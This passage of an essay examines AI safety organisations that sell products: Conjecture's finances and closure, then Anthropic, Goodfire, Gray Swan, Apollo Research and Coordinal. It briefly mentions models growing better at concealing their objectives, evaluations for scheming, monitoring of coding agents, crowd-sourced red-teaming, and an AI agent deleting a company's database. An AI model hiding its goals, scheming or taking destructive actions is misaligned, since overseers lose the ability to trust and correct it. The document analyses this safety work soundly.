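In February 2024 Leahy mentioned the company's "first enterprise customers" and said it was looking for a few more, but did not name any. On a recruitment site, Conjecture claimed to work closely with the world's leading enterprises, again without naming them. In August 2025 Conjecture's product page advertised for new partners for Tactics and offered custom work to selected businesses. It is unclear how many customers there were, what they paid, or whether any used CoEm in daily work.

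Conjecture's revenue is not public either. According to Endole, the company filed its 2024 accounts in a format for small companies, which do not have to publish their sales. Its staff had also stopped growing and stayed at about twenty from mid-2023 to the end of 2024.

Welcome to the Jungle, another jobs site, lists two funding rounds of $10 million each, in February and October 2022, and none after that. If the list is complete, Conjecture raised twice what Omega estimated. Conjecture's accounts suggest a total nearer $27 million. If it spent $5 million in 2022 and then about $6 million a year more than it earned, as it did in 2024, $20 million would have lasted until the middle of 2025 and $27 million until the autumn of 2026. These rough estimates suggest that by early 2026 Conjecture needed new money, much higher sales or lower costs.

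### Leahy's policy work and the end of Conjecture

Leahy was also becoming a prominent campaigner. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Omega understood that he was doing a lot of outreach to British policymakers and to capabilities researchers at other companies. That autumn, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit, he worked with the nonprofit ControlAI to press governments for a pause on AGI development, and accused large AI companies of trying to escape regulation. ControlAI's goal, according to its *Superintelligent AI*, is to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

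Conjecture's need for investors and outside models does not seem to have softened his criticism. In the same document that advertised Tactics, he and Alfour called Anthropic's release of AI agents that operate a user's computer "reckless carcinogenic pollution". They joked that a cancerous tumour, with all its growth, sounded like a great VC investment. They also accused technology companies of killing SB 1047, a California bill that they said would have made AI developers liable for damage above $500 million.

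This is fairly good evidence that commercial ties did not keep Leahy quiet, although nobody can tell from his public statements what he chose to leave out. Criticising the large developers also suited Conjecture, which was selling an alternative to their approach. A ban on superintelligence would have restricted bigger rivals while leaving bounded systems legal. There is no sign that this was his motive, and he kept campaigning after he left the company.

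In March 2026 Leahy published a retrospective on his website, announcing that the Conjecture project was ending. He joined ControlAI, which he had previously advised, as US Director. On 20 March Conjecture's home page still carried an invitation to request a demonstration. Later that year, on the Modern CTO Podcast, Leahy discussed why banning superintelligence outright might be the safest course.

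### How the critics' predictions turned out

Omega had predicted that competition would push Conjecture either to train state-of-the-art models or to rent them from competitors. According to Leahy, Conjecture did train such models, but competition over products was probably not the cause. Conjecture had planned to train them from its first week in public and was already developing large models in late 2022, before it released Verbalize. Its models also probably did not match the best ones, since the leading developers had far more money. Nothing indicates that Conjecture broke its promise not to push the frontier.

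Omega was more accurate about dependence on other companies' models. Tactics sent work to outside providers, so its success would have brought them revenue. A platform that makes AI applications easier to build can also increase demand for models, which is a capabilities externality. Tactics had so few known customers that the effect was probably tiny.

The prediction that Conjecture would turn to larger models if its products stalled seems to have been wrong. The company called uncontrolled scaling dangerous, stayed at about twenty people and moved toward fine-tuning. Its founders deserve a little credit for this, but Conjecture could not have paid for a serious attempt at scaling, and it is unknown what they would have done with a hundred times as much money.

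Omega's argument that investors would want to see a path to profit before giving Conjecture more money is harder to check. No later round is known, which fits the argument, but the founders may not have tried to raise one. Marius had replied that the investors cared about catastrophic risks. This view gained some support in 2023, when Ian Hogarth, whose firm Plural had backed Conjecture, became head of the British government's new AI safety taskforce. However, investors who care about safety may still decline to fund another round.

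Conjecture appears to have failed commercially, since it neither grew large nor lasted. Critics mainly feared that selling products would worsen the AI race, and the company's failure doesn't show that it did. The lack of visible harm doesn't show that the plan was safe either, because the harm Omega described would have come mostly from a product that sold well. The products more likely harmed Conjecture's own research, since staff who built databases and login systems for Tactics had less time for alignment.

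## What other safety organisations that sell products show

Conjecture's troubles could have come from selling products at all, or from selling Verbalize and Tactics when it did. Among other safety-minded companies, Anthropic sells general-purpose models, Goodfire and Gray Swan sell tools for understanding or attacking models, and Apollo Research tests models and monitors AI agents. Coordinal Research, a start-up that wanted to automate safety experiments, wound down in 2026 without getting a product to market.

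Five companies are too few to show how often such businesses fail or do harm. Even in a random sample, one closure in five would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 1% to 70%. The four survivors have all raised money since January 2026, but that is weak evidence that they will last. At the end of 2022, Conjecture had recently raised money too.

### A test for safety products

In *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, defended selling safety products, but only if improving them for customers also makes advanced AI safer. Otherwise, he argued, the company will get "pulled sideways" into work that pays better and helps less.

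He expected the first systems able to automate AI research to be scaled-up versions of today's. If so, a tool that catches a coding agent leaking a company's data could later help catch an agent that schemes against its developer. He accepted that anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on new theory should reject his argument. He also wanted theory and most governance work to stay in nonprofits or governments, because such work rarely has a business case.

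Like Conjecture's founders, Hobbhahn wanted scale. He thought organisations might be able to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture capital moves faster than charitable funding. He also valued customers because researchers can learn from the real failures and data they supply, which are otherwise hard to get.

Verbalize fails his test because better transcription does not make AI safer. Cognitive emulation might have passed, but Tactics customers did not have to use it.

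One reader of Hobbhahn's essay thought founders should worry less about the first product. The reader argued that successful start-ups often change direction, so a founder can find something that sells and return to safety later with more money and staff. Conjecture tried something similar with Verbalize, but Verbalize never visibly funded the company's second product. Hobbhahn also worried that people can almost always find a reason why giving up some safety for profit will help in the long run.

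### Anthropic

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models to businesses and individuals. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and that its sales were running at more than $47 billion a year. It planned to spend the money on safety research and computing power, among other things. The round was more than two thousand times the roughly $27 million that Conjecture may have raised in total. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised another $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

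Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, calls this form consistent with the company's commitment to AI safety. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the difference the form can make with Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth, so its directors had a duty to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a PBC could have considered that objection. But they also have wide leeway to decide what counts as a benefit, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University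 said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic elects a majority of the company's board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' help, and that the trust would run the company only once enough founders had left. On his reading, Anthropic has something like the springing governance that Omega wanted for Conjecture, but it takes effect when enough founders leave. Until then, outsiders have to trust the founders, as they had to trust Leahy.

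Anthropic does need more capable models to earn more revenue. Mowshowitz described its core plan as using AI to improve AI, and noted that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also reported that its sales grew "only" 45% in the third quarter, after a period when its models had competed less well. Omega's argument that competition pushes a safety company toward the frontier therefore fits Anthropic much better than Conjecture. Anthropic can reply that it uses the revenue to study the most capable models, which small organisations can't afford to build. But by Mowshowitz's account, it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

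Revenue has made Anthropic less dependent on its next funding round. Mowshowitz calculated that it had about $131 billion on hand of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. But it had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times its cash, so it has to keep selling on a huge scale to pay for that.

Investors did not seem to mind bad news about safety. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic told them AI could threaten humanity's existence and that its models had become better at concealing their objectives. The shares still opened 34% above the offer price. Investors may have already known Anthropic's views, or expected the profits to come before any catastrophe.

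One customer, the US government, did punish Anthropic, but for restricting how its models could be used rather than for a research finding. The government wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or decide against them. It was able to refuse because it had so many other buyers, whereas a company that depended on one government contract might have had to give in or close.

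### Goodfire and Gray Swan

Goodfire, which works on interpretability, is also a PBC. It gives its mission as understanding and deliberately designing superintelligent AI. It raised $7 million in its seed round and $50 million in its second, described in *Announcing our $50M Series A*. In February 2026 it announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, bringing the total for the three rounds to $207 million.

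Goodfire's platform lets customers look inside a model, change its behaviour and monitor it in use. The company names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, among its partners. Goodfire and Prima Mente found a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying what Prima Mente's model of how cells regulate their genes had learned. Such work does not require a more capable general-purpose model, so Goodfire can grow without joining the race to build one.

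A safety company's tools can improve other people's models. Goodfire used interpretability to train a language model to make up facts half as often, which makes the model more trustworthy and easier to sell. The company said it was putting more effort into training. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by an adviser to ControlAI, the nonprofit Leahy later joined, described Goodfire as using interpretability to make models more capable. A commenter called this unfair because it left out the rest of Goodfire's work, but also wished the company did less work on capabilities.

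A reader of Hobbhahn's essay thought the overlap was an advantage. Researchers call the extra cost of making a system safe an alignment tax. If safety work makes a product more valuable, the tax is negative and developers will pay for the work voluntarily. The reader and the ControlAI adviser were describing the same effect. Developers will adopt a technique that improves their products, then use the money it earns them to build stronger models. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much safer the technique makes the most dangerous systems, which a lower rate of invented facts does not show.

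Gray Swan, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, sells security products for AI systems. Link (2026) announced in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* that the company had raised $40 million and had more than 20 customers, including leading AI developers and large businesses. He did not give the company's legal form. More than 15,000 people take part in its Arena, a continuous competition to make AI models misbehave. Gray Swan uses their attacks to train Shade, which tests customers' systems automatically, and Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour while a system is running.

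This comes close to meeting Hobbhahn's condition, at least for attacks by outsiders. Madrona, one of the lead investors, argued in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* that the company's product and its testing for AI developers "are the same work". Madrona has an interest in praising its own investment, but the link is plausible, since an attack that works on a new model may soon threaten the businesses that use it.

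Gray Swan can earn more without building better models, but it benefits when businesses use more AI agents. Madrona reported that corporate security chiefs thought Gray Swan would let their companies deploy agents. If they were right, Gray Swan's success increases AI developers' sales. Ben Pace and Omega had feared that Conjecture's products would bring money into AI in much the same way. Unlike Conjecture's products, though, Gray Swan's offer some protection.

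Customers who hire either company to find faults have little reason to punish it for finding them, as long as it tells them privately. Publishing the faults is riskier for the company. Gray Swan's announcement emphasised that 11 recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model, mention the company. If a developer dropped Gray Swan, it would lose a fee and part of what it advertises to everyone else. Gray Swan also has a personal connection to OpenAI, since PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes co-founder Zico Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. There is no sign that Gray Swan has softened a finding for a customer.

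### Apollo Research and the companies it tests

Apollo tests leading models for dangerous behaviour such as scheming. It began as a nonprofit project, but in January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit, and that it expected AI safety to become a large market. The investment firm 50Y led its seed round. Apollo did not disclose the amount or how much AI developers pay it. Charitable funders continue to support its governance work and some of its research.

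Investors offered more in the round than Apollo wanted, so it could choose sympathetic ones, as Conjecture's founders had planned to do. Apollo also reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo. If the board grows to six, a second seat will go to a mission director. These directors can raise objections on the board but can't win a vote on their own.

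Apollo's income does not depend on building more capable models, although new models give it more to test. The greater difficulty is that it needs the cooperation of the companies it judges. The ControlAI adviser pointed out that AI developers decide whether and when evaluators get access to a model, and what they must keep secret. Insiders had told the adviser that they could not publicly oppose developers without losing access. The chief executive of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had said in an interview that secrecy agreements left it with no formal authority to raise the alarm.

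These complaints were mostly about organisations that the adviser believed were testing models free of charge, so staying a nonprofit does not make an evaluator independent. A developer can punish an evaluator by withdrawing access to its models and, if it is a paying customer, by withdrawing its payments. Selling to other customers can reduce the harm from lost payments, but not from lost access. Suppose that two developers supply half of an evaluator's income in equal shares, and one leaves after an unwelcome report. The evaluator loses a quarter of its income. If the two had supplied only a tenth, it would lose a twentieth.

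Apollo Research sells Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents for dangerous behaviour, which gives it a chance to earn money from companies it does not evaluate. But Hobbhahn also warned that an evaluator with too few customers among AI developers may turn to ordinary businesses and make products for them that do nothing for the safety of advanced AI. If it keeps selling to developers, they may ask for capability tests and training tasks, which can pay better than safety tests.

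One commenter defended evaluators against the ControlAI adviser, believing they had helped to pass laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Another argued that lawmakers would find it easier to require outside testing if experienced testers already existed. A law guaranteeing access would remove developers' main means of punishing evaluators. The adviser thought evaluators had instead drawn effort away from passing laws that would really constrain developers.

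Apollo Research has continued to criticise how developers arrange testing. In September 2026 it argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that began earlier in development, and that outside evaluators needed the same access as employees. This is weak evidence that Apollo can still speak up, since more access would also mean more paid work for evaluators. Publicly opposing a customer's release of a model would be stronger evidence.

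### Coordinal and dependence on donors

Coordinal's founder wanted researchers to be able to type a request into a system, such as to repeat a published experiment with one change. The system would then set up the computers, write and run the code, and return a report. In 2025 the company raised $125,000 from an investor, a small fraction of what Hobbhahn had in mind. The founder later wrote that more than half of such a sum goes to computing and contractors, and that the rest pays two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for at most six months.

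In early 2026 Coordinal's founder made a last attempt to win funding. Coordinal's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, where 1 matches the reference solutions. But a friend who tried the app could not work out how to use it. The founder asked Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, for $1 million, which it refused in April because of too little research experience.

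Coordinal never had enough customers for commercial pressure to distort its work. It ran out of money and energy, and the founder also blamed trying to do three jobs at once, showing the work to too few people, and two splits with co-founders. Depending on donors made things worse, because grant decisions could take six months and the founder saw only one large funder for nonprofits of this kind. Luthien, another small safety group, also cited slow grants as a reason for becoming a public benefit corporation. Hobbhahn suggested that funders pay for six months of exploration and decide afterwards whether the money counts as a donation or an investment. This might have helped Coordinal, which spent months unsure what kind of organisation to be.

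Donors can also draw an organisation away from its priorities. Before Conjecture sold anything, it had already shaped its research to suit what funders could easily judge. Coordinal's founder thought nonprofit funding favoured research credentials and widely accepted ideas, while investors mostly wanted security software. An organisation with both kinds of funder, such as Apollo, has a slightly wider choice of projects, but a project that neither kind likes still goes unfunded.

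Coordinal and Conjecture both built general tools on top of language models, which exposed them to competition from the companies that made the models. Coordinal's founder watched Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, take over one feature after another. Goodfire and Gray Swan are in a better position as long as AI developers would rather buy their expertise than reproduce it. Apollo's Watcher may be more exposed, because developers have begun to add oversight features to their own agents. Hobbhahn argued that independent companies would still be useful because they have less reason to overlook a developer's faults than the developer does.

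Timing may matter as much as the choice of product. Hobbhahn thought the market had changed rapidly since late 2024, as ordinary customers began to experience failures that safety researchers had predicted, such as an AI agent deleting a company's database. Conjecture released Verbalize almost two years before that, when protection against such agents would have had few buyers.
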